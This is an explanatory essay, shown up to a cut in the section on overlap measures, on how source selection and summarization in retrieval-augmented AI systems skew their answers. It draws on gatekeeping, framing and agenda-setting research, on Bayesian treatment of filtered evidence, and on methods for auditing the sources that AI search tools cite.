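# How source selection and summarization in retrieval shape an AI system's beliefs

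## How retrieval works, and what media research says about selection and framing

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents for a question, and a language model answers using those documents as well as its training. A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. The knowledge it gains from training ends at some date and comes without sources, and retrieval is meant to make up for both limitations. AI search products such as Perplexity use RAG, as do many systems that companies run over their own files and systems that forecast events from the news.

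The drawback is that the answer depends on whatever text reaches the model. Journalists choose which events to report, a search system chooses among their reports, and a summary keeps only some of the sentences. These choices can make the answer misleading even when every sentence at each step is true. Media researchers have studied journalists' choices since the 1940s, and their concepts apply fairly well to search and summarization, with a couple of exceptions that matter to an auditor.

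### One question through the pipeline

Suppose someone asks a RAG system on December 5, 2026 whether the US Federal Reserve will cut its key interest rate by the end of June 2027. The Fed has been raising rates, and Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reported that another quarter-point rise, to about 4.1%, was widely expected on December 9. A cut by June would therefore be a reversal.

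The pipeline is the chain of steps from question to answer, and it typically has five steps. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) describes a forecasting system that roughly follows them.

The model begins by writing search queries, such as "Fed rate cut June 2027", "Fed December meeting" and "US inflation forecast". Articles that these queries don't retrieve can't affect the later steps. A query containing "cut" favors articles that discuss cuts. None of the three is likely to retrieve an article about people leaving the workforce, although that can affect wages and therefore inflation.

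The queries go to a retriever, the component that finds and ranks documents by their match to a query. Some retrievers count shared words and give rare words more weight. Others turn the query and each document into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and rank the documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's. Either way, the score measures resemblance to the query, not how strong the document is as evidence. The retriever returns perhaps the top twenty documents. If six newspapers ran the same agency story, that one report may fill six of the twenty places.

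A relevance filter then scores the retrieved documents and discards those below a cut-off. The filter is often a language model instructed to rate each document on a short scale. It tends to discard background material. A table of labor-force figures that never mentions the Fed may get a low score, while a columnist's guess about June gets a high one.

The system then summarizes each remaining article, which may shorten it from 800 words to 80. Qualifications are easy to cut. For example, an economist's remark that rates could fall if unemployment rose above 5% can become "economists see room for cuts". The summaries make up the context, the text the model receives before it answers.

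Finally, the model gives a judgment, such as a probability of 8%. The number doesn't show how the model reached it. It could be based on fifteen independent reports or on fifteen copies of one news agency story.

Later steps in retrieval cannot restore what earlier steps dropped, and some losses are harder to find than others. An auditor can catch a bad summary by comparing it with the article, but the logs contain no record of an article that no query reached.

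### What "belief" means here

Here, a model's belief about a question means the answer it states, the probability it gives, or the action it chooses. For the Fed question, that could be the sentence "a cut by June is unlikely", a probability of 8%, or, if the model manages a company's cash, the decision to keep the money in a floating-rate account. These can be inconsistent. A model may call a cut "unlikely" and then give it a 35% probability, so auditors have to decide in advance which one to measure.

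None of this requires a claim about inner states, because the thing to explain is a difference between outputs. Write p(C) for the probability that the model gives with context C. An ablation is a test that changes or removes one input and holds the rest fixed, and the effect of swapping context C for context C′ is

p(C) − p(C′).

If a model estimates a probability of 8% with the retrieved articles and 20% without them, the articles lowered its estimate by 12 percentage points. This is true regardless of how the model reached either estimate. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, each estimate should be an average over several runs.

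### Gatekeeping

Gatekeeping means deciding which events and documents reach an audience. The term came from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who pictured news as moving through channels with gates, each controlled by a rule or a person. *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964, reprinted from a 1950 article) analyzed the dispatches that a wire editor at a Midwestern morning newspaper rejected during one week in February 1949. The editor saved every rejected dispatch and, after finishing his pages each night, wrote on each one why he had rejected it, if he could remember.

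The editor, whom White called "Mr. Gates", received about 12,000 column inches of copy from three news agencies and printed 1,297, roughly a tenth. He rejected one story with the note "He's too Red" and marked another, on an old-age pension scheme he thought little of, "Never use this". White concluded that the selection of news is "highly subjective".

White's own tally suggests that conclusion is a little strong. Of the 1,333 reasons in his table, 423 were that the event was not worth reporting. The other 910 concerned the choice among available reports, and 640 of those were lack of space or late arrival. Stories that came in later in the evening were more likely to get a note about space, so many rejections that look like the editor's taste happened because the page was already full.

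Mr. Gates told White that he went for human interest stories "in a big way", but they made up 35% of the copy he received and only 23% of what he printed. He used about 7% of the human interest copy and 31% of the science copy. His account of his preferences was a poor guide to what he printed. A language model used as a relevance filter will also give reasons on request, and those reasons are worth checking against a count of what it received and what it let through.

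Gatekeeping corresponds most closely to the retriever's cut-off and the relevance filter, which let through a fixed number of candidates. In *Robo-Reporters*, Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee (2026) ran four agent designs, all on the same language model, through 50 journalism tasks. They could follow the filtering stage by stage in only one design, which rejected 71.7% of its sources, and they compared this rate with the classic figures for human gatekeepers. In the designs built on software frameworks, the filtering happened inside the framework, where the researchers couldn't observe it. A rejection rate is not evidence of bias by itself. Bias depends on whether the discarded documents differ from the ones that got through, so an editor who threw away nine-tenths of the copy at random would distort nothing on average.

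AI search systems also do more than select sources. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, calls them new gatekeepers partly because they synthesize what they retrieve and make particular sources more prominent. Mr. Gates did a little of this too, since he edited the copy and wrote the headlines.

News can also be lopsided before it reaches the last gatekeeper. Whitney (1982) cites a study by Gold and Simmons of 24 Iowa dailies that took all their state, national and international news from a single Associated Press circuit. Gold and Simmons ranked the types of news by their share of what the agency sent, and again by their share of what the papers printed. The rankings agreed closely, with a coefficient of concordance of 0.915, where 1 is perfect agreement. White's introduction to the reprint mentions a similar result from Walter Gieber, who studied 16 Wisconsin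 wire editors in 1956 and found them "passive". A retrieval system that selects evenly from a lopsided pool of documents will likewise produce a lopsided context, so a lopsided context is a reason to check the pool first.

### News values

Furthest upstream are the journalists who picked the events. Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, asked how events become news, and reasoned from the picture of a listener turning a radio dial through hundreds of stations. They arrived at twelve factors. An event has a better chance if it

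- fits the publication's rhythm, is large, and has a clear meaning;
- is culturally close or relevant to the audience;
- matches expectations, yet is surprising within them;
- continues a running story or balances the page;
- involves elite nations, elite people or identifiable individuals;
- is negative.

The factor Galtung and Ruge called frequency matters a lot for the Fed question. Daily papers favor events that begin and end between two issues, so they notice a dam's inauguration but not its construction. A monthly payroll figure suits a daily paper very well. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the US labor force also shrank by a million over the past year, but a retriever will find fewer articles about that because the change was gradual.

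Galtung and Ruge further proposed that whatever makes an item newsworthy becomes exaggerated once somebody selects the item, and that selection and exaggeration recur at every link from event to reader. The idea of repetition also applies directly to a retrieval pipeline, where a small lean at each step compounds. Suppose half the available articles point towards a cut and half away from one, and each of three steps keeps 60% of the first group and 50% of the second. The odds shift by (0.6/0.5)³, or about 1.73, so a ten-point gap that might seem minor at one step turns an even pool into a context split 63 to 37. In many systems a single language model writes the queries, scores the documents and summarizes them, which makes the steps more likely to lean the same way.

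The evidence behind the twelve factors is thinner than their fame suggests. Galtung and Ruge coded 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers on crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They mainly tested whether an event that is weak on one factor needs strength on another to get into print. If it does, stories about ordinary people should be more negative than stories about leaders. The results went in the predicted direction in 23 of 27 comparisons, but the comparisons were not independent of each other. The data did not clearly support the parallel prediction that news from distant nations would be more negative. Galtung and Ruge acknowledged that they had no record of what actually happened in the three countries, so they could describe patterns in the news but could not show how far selection had produced them. *International News*, a later critique in the same journal, found that most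 attempts to test the theory also neglected data from outside the news, and expressed doubt that anyone could disprove the theory as a whole. Harcup and O'Neill (2001) updated the list in *What Is News* and conceded that they could not explain why so many events that meet the criteria stay out of the papers.

An auditor studying what happens after retrieval has an advantage over these researchers, because the retrieved documents can serve as the baseline the researchers lacked. But the auditor also lacks a baseline for events that nobody reported.

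### Agenda-setting

In agenda-setting, people come to think an issue is more important because the news covers it more. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) tested this idea in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters what the key issues were and measured how much attention each issue received in the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town. The correlation between the emphasis on issues in major news items and the voters' judgments of their importance was 0.967.

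That correlation rests on five broad issues, and a very high correlation is not hard to get with five data points. It also doesn't show who influences whom, since editors may follow their readers, or both may follow events. Later work is more consistent. In a review of the field, McCombs reports that the vast majority of such comparisons yield correlations of 0.50 or better, and that one covering the whole of the 1960s gave 0.78. *Tracing the Time Lag in Agenda-Setting* (Stone and McCombs, 1981) estimates from data in Charlotte and Syracuse that a topic takes two to six months to register among the public's top few issues.

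In a retrieval pipeline, the closest equivalent to amount of coverage is the number of retrieved documents on each theme. If twelve of fifteen summaries concern jobs and one concerns inflation, jobs may well dominate the answer. But the analogy is limited because coverage shifts a voter's ranking of the country's problems over months, while a model given one question doesn't rank issues by importance beyond that question. The retrieved articles are also gone when the run ends, unless the system has a memory or a developer later trains on them. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes a closer match, an extension of agenda-setting from the prominence of issues to the prominence of an issue's attributes. For the Fed question, the attributes would be hiring, prices, politics and so on.

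Models also differ from the Chapel Hill voters in a way that helps the auditor. The Chapel Hill correlation left the causal question open, because nobody could repeat September 1968 with the same voters reading different newspapers. An auditor can ask a model the same question again with different sources, as many times as the budget allows, and so can answer the causal question by running the ablation.

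### Framing

Coverage of the same theme can still lead readers to different conclusions. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, so as to promote a particular reading. A frame may define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment or recommend a remedy, and one sentence can do more than one of these. For example, CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connected slower hiring with elevated interest rates and inflation. If a summarizer keeps the first of these causes and drops the second, a rate cut can look like the obvious remedy. Entman stressed that what a frame leaves out may guide an audience as much as what it includes.

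The best-known experiment on framing predates the definition. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave students a short classroom questionnaire about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent took the certain option. A separate group of 155 read the same programs described in terms of deaths: 400 people die for certain, or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. In this group, 22% took the certain option. Saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400, so the wording alone changed which option most students chose.

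Framing applies most naturally to the summary step, and also to the wording of the question, since "will the Fed cut?" and "will the Fed hold or raise?" ask for the same information. The experiment supports weaker conclusions about summaries than people sometimes draw, because both groups of students had all the facts. A summary usually changes which facts are present, and someone who revises an estimate after seeing different facts has made no logical error. The effects of wording and of fact selection need separate tests, one that rewords a fixed set of facts and one that adds or removes some.

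The size of framing's effect on people doesn't carry over to models either. Entman argues that salience depends on both the text and the ideas a reader already holds, so a frame that an analyst finds in a text may not affect its audience. A model has whatever it learned in training in place of those ideas, so researchers have to measure how susceptible it is to framing.

### Informational bias

Writers can give very different accounts of the US jobs report of December 4, 2026 by choosing different true facts. Here are two short articles that someone could write from the figures and quotations in Rainey and Inquisitr.

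> Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, though analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Revisions took another 78,000 off the totals for September and October. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal, called the report "shockingly bad".

> Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November, the lowest since January 2025. Private employers added jobs, with gains in healthcare, manufacturing and construction. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, called the report "awesomely strong".

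Every sentence in both versions is accurate. Someone who saw only the version about job losses would probably raise their estimate of the chance of a rate cut by June, and someone who saw only the version about unemployment would probably lower it. Both omit Rainey's figure for the workforce, which shrank by about 178,000, so unemployment could fall while jobs disappeared. They also omit inflation of 3.7%, which matters to the Fed at least as much.

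Published coverage was fuller than this, but the headlines often were not. Brown (2026) led with the loss in the headline *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*. A Georgia television station's copy of the Associated Press story *November jobs report* (2026) has two titles. The page's title field reads "November jobs report: U.S. employers cut 6,000 jobs", while its tracking code records the post as "Unemployment falls to 4% despite job losses and slower wage growth". A retriever that gives weight to titles could rank the same story differently depending on which title it indexed.

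This kind of slant, which comes from the true facts a writer includes, leaves out or stresses, is called informational bias. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes it from lexical bias, which comes from word choice. The researchers collected articles on 100 news events from 2010 to 2019, with one per event from each of Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post. Annotators who did not know which outlet each article came from marked every passage likely to sway a reader's feelings about the main people or groups involved. Of the 1,727 passages they marked, 1,249 (72%) were informational. Lexical bias was concentrated near the top of articles, while informational bias appeared throughout. Nearly half of the informational cases were inside quotations, as is much of the slant in the two jobs articles.

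Instructing a summarizer to use neutral language therefore addresses the smaller part of the problem, because it removes loaded adjectives but doesn't change which facts were selected. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) apply the concept to retrieval systems because checking each claim against the facts will not catch a skewed selection.

Even people find informational bias hard to identify consistently. When two of Fan and colleagues' annotators worked separately, the overlap between the passages they marked as informational bias was only 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. They often disagreed about whether a detail was relevant background or an attempt to sway readers. They also could mark only what an article included, not the facts it left out. They settled many disagreements by checking the other two articles on the same event, since a detail that another outlet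 had included was probably relevant. An AI system can't make that comparison if its retrieval pipeline passes on only one article per event.

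## What a careful reader should conclude from selected reports

An auditor needs to know what a reader would have concluded from an undistorted selection before calling either of the two invented jobs articles distorted. Probability theory supplies part of this standard, because it can determine what a reader should conclude from a report if the reader knows how such reports come to appear. It doesn't determine which reports a system should choose, and people who agree on every probability can still disagree about that.

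### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. Write H for a claim, such as "this airline will file for bankruptcy within a year", and R for the appearance of a certain report. The rule applies to the claim and to its opposite:

P(H | R) × P(R) = P(R | H) × P(H)

P(not H | R) × P(R) = P(R | not H) × P(not H)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(R) and leaves the odds form:

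P(H | R) / P(not H | R) = [P(R | H) / P(R | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The odds that a claim is true after a report appears are the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability that the report would appear if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would appear if the claim were false.

R is the event that the report appears, not that its sentences are true. A reader can check every figure in a column headed "Bankruptcy looms" and still not know how much weight to give it. If the columnist would have written it about any airline with a bad quarter, the ratio is close to 1 and the column is very weak evidence, even if it is accurate.

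In *Man-Bites-Dog Business Cycles*, Nimark (2013) uses the same division to separate news from statistics. Statistical agencies normally publish on a schedule whatever the figures are, so the contents of the jobs report on December 4 were evidence about the economy, but its appearance was not. Newspapers choose stories partly because they are unusual, so the fact that a story ran is itself evidence.

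### One article, five copies and no article

Suppose 15% of airlines in this one's financial position go bankrupt within a year. An article suggesting that bankruptcy is coming appears with probability 0.9 if the airline will fail and 0.6 if it won't, since reporters write about troubled airlines anyway. (These numbers are invented.) The odds of bankruptcy start at 0.15/0.85, or 0.176. Seeing the article multiplies them by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.265 and the probability to about 21%. The table compares this answer with two mistaken ones, and with the right answer when no article appears.

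| What the reader does | Ratio applied | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reads one article and weighs it correctly | 1.5 | 21% |
| Takes the article for strong evidence | 5 | 47% |
| Counts five copies of one wire story as five independent reports | 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 | 57% |
| Learns that no article appeared, and weighs that correctly | 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 | 4% |

A reader who applies a ratio of 5 has probably noticed how well the article fits a coming bankruptcy but forgotten how often such articles appear about airlines that survive. If that false-alarm rate were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the right answer would be 35%, and if it were 0.9, the article would leave the estimate at 15%. An auditor can estimate the rate, which fact-checking won't reveal, by taking past airlines that looked equally weak but survived and counting how many attracted such an article.

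The reader who reaches 57% has multiplied ratios that don't belong together. For a second report, the correct ratio takes the first one as given:

P(R₂ | H, R₁) / P(R₂ | not H, R₁)

Once a news agency has sent out a story, whether a subscribing paper prints it depends mostly on things like space and the time of day, as it did for Mr. Gates, and hardly at all on whether the airline will fail. The ratio for each further copy is therefore about 1, and the estimate stays near 21%. Removing word-for-word duplicates handles the easiest version of this problem. If five reporters phone the same analyst, they will write five different texts that together contain little more evidence than one, and comparing the wording won't reveal the shared source.

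Nimark proves that when unusual events are more likely to make the news, the absence of a report should shift belief towards the more usual outcome. In the airline example, the probability falls from 15% to about 4%. But a pipeline that passes on only articles gives the model no sign that reports are absent. A search that finds nothing leaves the context empty or fills it with loosely related articles, so the model has no reason to go below 15%.

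This adds up over many questions. With these numbers, an article appears for 64.5% of airlines. A model that reads and weighs every article correctly will estimate a 21% chance of failure for those airlines and 15% for the rest. Its average estimate will be nearly 19%, although only 15% of the airlines fail.

Telling the model that a search came back empty only partly solves the problem, because the search may have missed relevant articles. If the retriever finds only half of the existing articles, an empty result should lower the estimate to about 12%, not 4%.

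### How far coverage departs from real frequencies

The airline's numbers are made up, but the gap between coverage and events is real. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) measured it for 15 causes that accounted for 76% of US deaths in 2023, comparing each cause's share of those deaths with its share of mentions in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News's website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths and received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together received more than half of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States that year, and its share of the newspaper's coverage was over 18,000 times its share of deaths. The study counted articles that mention a cause, not reports of particular deaths, so the terrorism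 figure is best taken as a rough order of magnitude.

The three outlets' coverage of causes of death was much closer to each other's than to the mortality statistics. Adding Fox News articles to a context full of New York Times articles may balance its politics, but it does very little to make the context more accurate about what kills people. All three outlets select stories for qualities such as surprise and negativity.

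Inferring a trend from changes in coverage is no safer than inferring how common something is from the amount of coverage. Our World in Data cites research finding that changes in death rates explain only a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage. It also notes that in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans thought there was more crime than a year earlier, although crime fell a lot over the period.

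A reader who knows the size of such a distortion can correct for it. Heart disease caused 29% of the deaths but received 2.8% of the New York Times's coverage, about a tenth of its proportional share. Each homicide death drew more than 400 times as many mentions as each death from heart disease, and dividing the homicide mentions by that factor recovers the relative death rates. But calculating the factor requires an independent record as complete as death certificates, and few subjects have one.

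When reports are selected for being unusual, this also affects how certain a reader should be. Nimark's example is a Bloomberg Television segment that covers the few shares with the day's largest price movements. A viewer who hears only a company's name should think a big rise or fall more likely than usual. If the rest of the report is vague enough, the viewer should be less certain about the price than before the report.

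### Filtered evidence

News editors mostly aren't trying to deceive anyone, but Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, considers a speaker who may be, and who must tell the truth but can choose which truths to tell. In the essay's example, a coin is biased to land heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and the two biases are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads.

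Each head doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, and each tail halves them. If the speaker chose in advance to report those three flips, the odds are 8 to 1 that it favors heads. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 1 to 16. If the speaker would report those flips only when all ten together made a heads-biased coin more than 98% likely, at least eight of the ten were heads, and the odds are 64 to 1 or better. The report is true and identical in all three cases, so the listener can't tell from it alone which odds are right.

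A model that receives the summary "three economists expect a cut" cannot determine from it whether the pipeline found three economists and reported them all, or found forty and kept the three who mentioned a cut.

In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky adds that the point at which an advocate runs out of arguments is also informative, since someone with a better case could have continued. Retrieval tends to remove this clue, because a retriever set to return twenty documents will return twenty whether thirty or thirty thousand were available.

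*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a simulation to study how much damage true but selected results can do. It models a tactic of the US tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that stressed research favorable to smoking. In the simulation, treatment A works half the time and treatment B slightly more often, say 55% of the time. Scientists test the treatments, share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers start out doubtful about B, do no research, and listen to some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who passes on only the real studies in which B happened to succeed less than half the time.

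If each study has ten trials, about 26% of the studies of B will favor A by chance, so the propagandist has plenty of studies to share. In many of the simulations, the scientists correctly settled on B while the policy makers became almost certain of A, even though nobody had falsified or suppressed any results.

Policy makers were harder to fool when they listened to more of the scientists or when the scientists ran larger studies. With 1,000 trials per study, fewer than one study in a thousand would point the wrong way. Adding scientists did not generally help if each policy maker still listened to the same number, because the extra studies gave the propagandist more results that pointed the wrong way by chance. This implies that a larger pool of documents does not protect a retrieval system from slanted selection if the context stays the same size.

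Some of the propagandist's influence came from repetition, since a policy maker could receive the same study from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist lost some influence, particularly over policy makers who listened to many scientists, but the overall pattern remained. Removing duplicates is therefore worth doing, but it doesn't correct slanted selection.

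The paper's policy makers treat the propagandist's studies as a random sample, so the paper is generous in describing them as updating rationally on all the evidence available to them. Suppose a policy maker knew that twenty scientists were each testing B with ten trials, and that the propagandist passed on every bad result. The policy maker should then expect about five bad results if B works 55% of the time, and about ten if it works 45% of the time, so receiving five would be a good reason to prefer B. The simulation covers only readers who don't allow for this selection, and it leaves open how well a reader who did would fare.

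### When knowing the filter is enough

Economists have studied how a careful reader should treat selected reports. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked when a decision maker can rely on verifiable information from parties who want a particular decision. They found that a decision maker who thinks strategically, and who knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want, may be able to rely on it even if the parties don't compete.

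Suppose every house seller has an inspection report and can choose whether to show it. Sellers with good reports show them, so buyers assume that a hidden report is worse than average. Sellers whose reports are only slightly below average then gain by showing theirs too, which leads buyers to think even less of the reports that are still hidden. This continues until only sellers with the worst reports have nothing to gain by showing them. In Milgrom's earlier article, *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers also treat withheld information as unfavorable.

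The buyer in this story knows that an inspection report exists. A buyer who has never heard of inspections draws no conclusion from not seeing one. Milgrom and Roberts found that when a decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, even competition between the interested parties is not generally enough to bring out all the relevant information.

People often fail to infer that withheld information is probably unfavorable. In a laboratory game run by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, the players with private information disclosed what was favorable and withheld the rest. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* draws the lesson that consumers may give sellers too much credit when information is missing. *What is Newsworthy?* (Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) cites several other experiments in which many participants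 failed to make this kind of inference.

Opposed sources do help under some conditions. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) restates Milgrom and Roberts's result that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. It also gives an example where competition backfires. Two drug companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of being highly effective. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to be highly effective. If neither company reveals its data, each gets 25% of the customers on average. If both do, each gets 34%. But if only one does, it gets 20% and its rival gets 40%. Each company therefore does better by withholding its data, whatever the other does, and customers learn nothing. If each company could publish data on the other's drug,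 all the data would be revealed.

So a context with one source from each camp can still lack facts that neither camp had a reason to print, such as the shrinking workforce in the jobs example. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can drown out a rival's information with useless messages. That assumption fails in a retrieval pipeline, where copies of one story can crowd out other documents.

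A reader can't correct for selection without knowing the selection rule, or when the rule has removed the information that matters. If a reader knows only that the airline article's false-alarm rate is between 0.3 and 0.9, they can narrow the answer only to between 15% and 35%. A reader who learns that a filter dropped every document about inflation has a reason to be less confident about the Fed, but no reason to shift their view in either direction.

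Knowing that a filter exists can also become an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome argument, which Yudkowsky warns against. Someone who already knows the best points on their own side can't assume that more are hidden, so the opponent's facts still count. Suspicion makes more sense for someone hearing only one side of an unfamiliar question, as a model often does when answering about events after its training ended.

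### Four standards for a fair selection

An AI system's context can't hold every source, so someone has to decide what counts as a good selection. Auditors could require the selection to be proportional to actual events, to the weight of the evidence, or to what the public reads, or they could require equal space for each viewpoint. These standards conflict, and each suits some questions better than others.

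Reporting events in proportion to how often they happen works best for questions about frequency. If the context describes twenty weak airlines chosen at random, about three will have failed, and the model can infer a reasonable base rate without correcting for anything. But proportional reporting does not work as a general rule. Armona and colleagues point out that nobody wants a weather report that gives equal attention to sunny and snowy days in Los Angeles. They suggest that an outlet that cares about its audience should favor whatever differs most from what the audience expects.

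For a yes-or-no question, the measure used by Armona and colleagues is the squared gap between the expected probability and the outcome. If a reader gives the airline a 15% chance of bankruptcy, bankruptcy scores 0.85², or about 0.72, and survival scores 0.15², or about 0.02. They applied the measure to US network television news and found that it explained much or all of the apparent preference for bad unemployment news over good. An outlet can therefore serve its audience well and still leave an archive in which airlines seem to fail all the time. A pipeline is at fault if it treats that archive as a representative sample of events.

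For most factual questions, the weight of evidence is the best starting standard for selecting sources. A selection meets this standard if someone who reads it reaches about the same estimate as someone who reads everything available, counting copies once. If the whole pool fits in the context, an auditor can test this by comparing the model's estimate from the selection with its estimate from the pool. But somebody has to weigh the evidence before choosing it. Weatherall and colleagues observe that teachers and writers of literature reviews try to do this, and that it is hard to see how they could keep their own beliefs out of the choice. If one model both selects the documents and answers the question, it can choose documents that support a bad first guess.

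When a question is about the public, what the public reads is the right standard for selecting sources. To forecast a poll, or whether a scandal will force a minister out, the model should see roughly what voters saw. Duplicates should count, because a wire story in 400 newspapers reached more people than a story in one. This standard also means the builder doesn't have to judge the merits of each source. For questions about the world, however, it brings back the problem of the mortality figures. Our World in Data describes a loop in which readers click on rare and dramatic events, and outlets that need the traffic publish more stories about them.

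Equal space for each viewpoint makes most sense when the disagreement is about values. Whether a city should ban cars from its center depends partly on how people weigh quiet streets against convenience, and there may be no body of evidence that could determine how much coverage each side should get. Equal space also limits the harm a biased selector can do, because the selector can't shut one side out. Yudkowsky makes a similar case for courts, where two opposed advocates are almost as good as one curious inquirer, but notes that many real questions have more than two sides. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to cover controversial issues in a balanced way, which in practice meant roughly equal time. A retrieval pipeline can do the equivalent with stance quotas, which reserve places in the context for each side.

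The main objection is that giving each side equal space creates false balance by making a lopsided question look evenly divided. In 2004, Boykoff and Boykoff argued that leading US newspapers had misrepresented the science of global warming through balanced coverage. Suppose there are ten independent studies of a claim, and each of the eight in favor doubles the odds that it is true, while each of the two against halves them. A reader who starts at even odds should end at 64 to 1, or about 98%, after seeing all ten, but would stay at 50% after seeing only one from each side.

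Weatherall and colleagues also tested this standard. They replaced the propagandist with a journalist who shared one randomly chosen result for each treatment in each round, reusing an old result if one side had nothing new. They compared this with sharing two results at random and with sharing everything. Balanced reporting never made the policy makers more accurate on average, and often made them substantially less accurate. Their beliefs still moved towards the truth because the results in favor of the better treatment were stronger on average, but much more slowly. The policy makers caught up in later rounds, which a model that answers after a single round of reading doesn't have.

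A reader who knows that the journalist always presents one study from each side will rightly ignore the tie, but still can't tell that the studies split eight to two. The journalist also has to report the split, for instance by writing that eight of the ten studies support the claim.

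## Tracing which sources a system searches for, reads and cites

Checking a selection against any of these standards requires a record of what the system selected. A builder can get that record from the pipeline's logs. Someone auditing a commercial product usually sees only the question, the answer and its links, and has to infer the rest by asking many questions and counting the sources the answers link to.

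Researchers have published several audits of this kind since 2025, most of them about news. AI systems often cite almost entirely different sources for the same question. The sources depend on the searches a system writes and the sites it can open, and perhaps on how the user words the question.

### Running a source audit

An auditor starts by fixing a set of questions to put to every system. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) chose 24 topics, including the Gaza war and sea-level rise, and named each by the title of its Wikipedia article to keep slanted wording out of the search. Every evening for a week in May 2025, they asked three AI models for the ten latest news articles on each topic and ran the same topics through Google News. This produced 504 AI answers and 168 Google News lists.

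Invented questions make systems easy to compare but may not resemble what people ask. Yang instead analyzed 24,069 real conversations from a website where users put a question to two AI search models and pick the better answer. With real conversations, however, the researcher can't choose the questions, and most of these had nothing to do with politics. For a system that already has users, a reasonable compromise is to draw a random sample of their questions and keep it fixed.

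Researchers need to ask each question several times on the same day to measure how much a system's sources vary by chance, and again on later days to see whether a pattern outlasts one news story.

For every run, the auditor should keep separate lists of the queries the system wrote, the pages it opened and the pages it cited. Citations alone are a poor record of what a model read. The agent that Kraishan and colleagues followed stage by stage rejected most of the sources it consulted, and a page can influence an answer without being cited. Some products also list sources they never cite, so a listed page may have contributed nothing. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that 52% of the sources GPT-5 listed in its web search mode were not cited anywhere in the answer.

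The way an auditor collects answers also affects the results. Most companies offer an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send a model thousands of questions. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues needed details that the APIs left out, so they ran scripts that operated the public websites as a user would. But scripts can also collect answers that users never see. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results and found 157 that were present in the page's code but that Google never displayed, some with anti-vaccination content.

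The auditor then codes the sources by expanding any shortened links, reducing each link to its website, and looking up the site's type, political lean and reliability in an existing rating. Using two ratings helps because the result can depend on the rating. Minici and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's outlets were slightly less factual than those on Google News, according to the website Media Bias/Fact Check. But on a rating that Wikipedia's editors maintain, all three AI models chose more reliable outlets than Google News did. A website may also carry other publishers' stories, such as a news agency story on Yahoo, so the auditor should record the original publisher wherever the page names one.

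Finally, the auditor needs a baseline. Google News shows what an established aggregator would have offered. Web traffic shows what the public reads, and *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) used it as a baseline for how often AI models mentioned each Canadian outlet with web search off. Comparing one AI system with another shows only that they differ. None of these baselines measures the weight of the evidence, so a departure from Google News needs explaining but isn't necessarily an error.

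### Measuring concentration and overlap

The simplest measure of concentration is the share of citations that go to the most-cited outlet, or to the top twenty. Auditors also report the share of answers that cite an outlet at least once, which is usually much larger. If every answer has seven links and one newspaper supplies one of them in 58% of answers, that newspaper accounts for only about 8% of citations.

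For overlap between two systems, the usual measure is the Jaccard index. It divides the number of sources that both systems used by the number of distinct sources that either used:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

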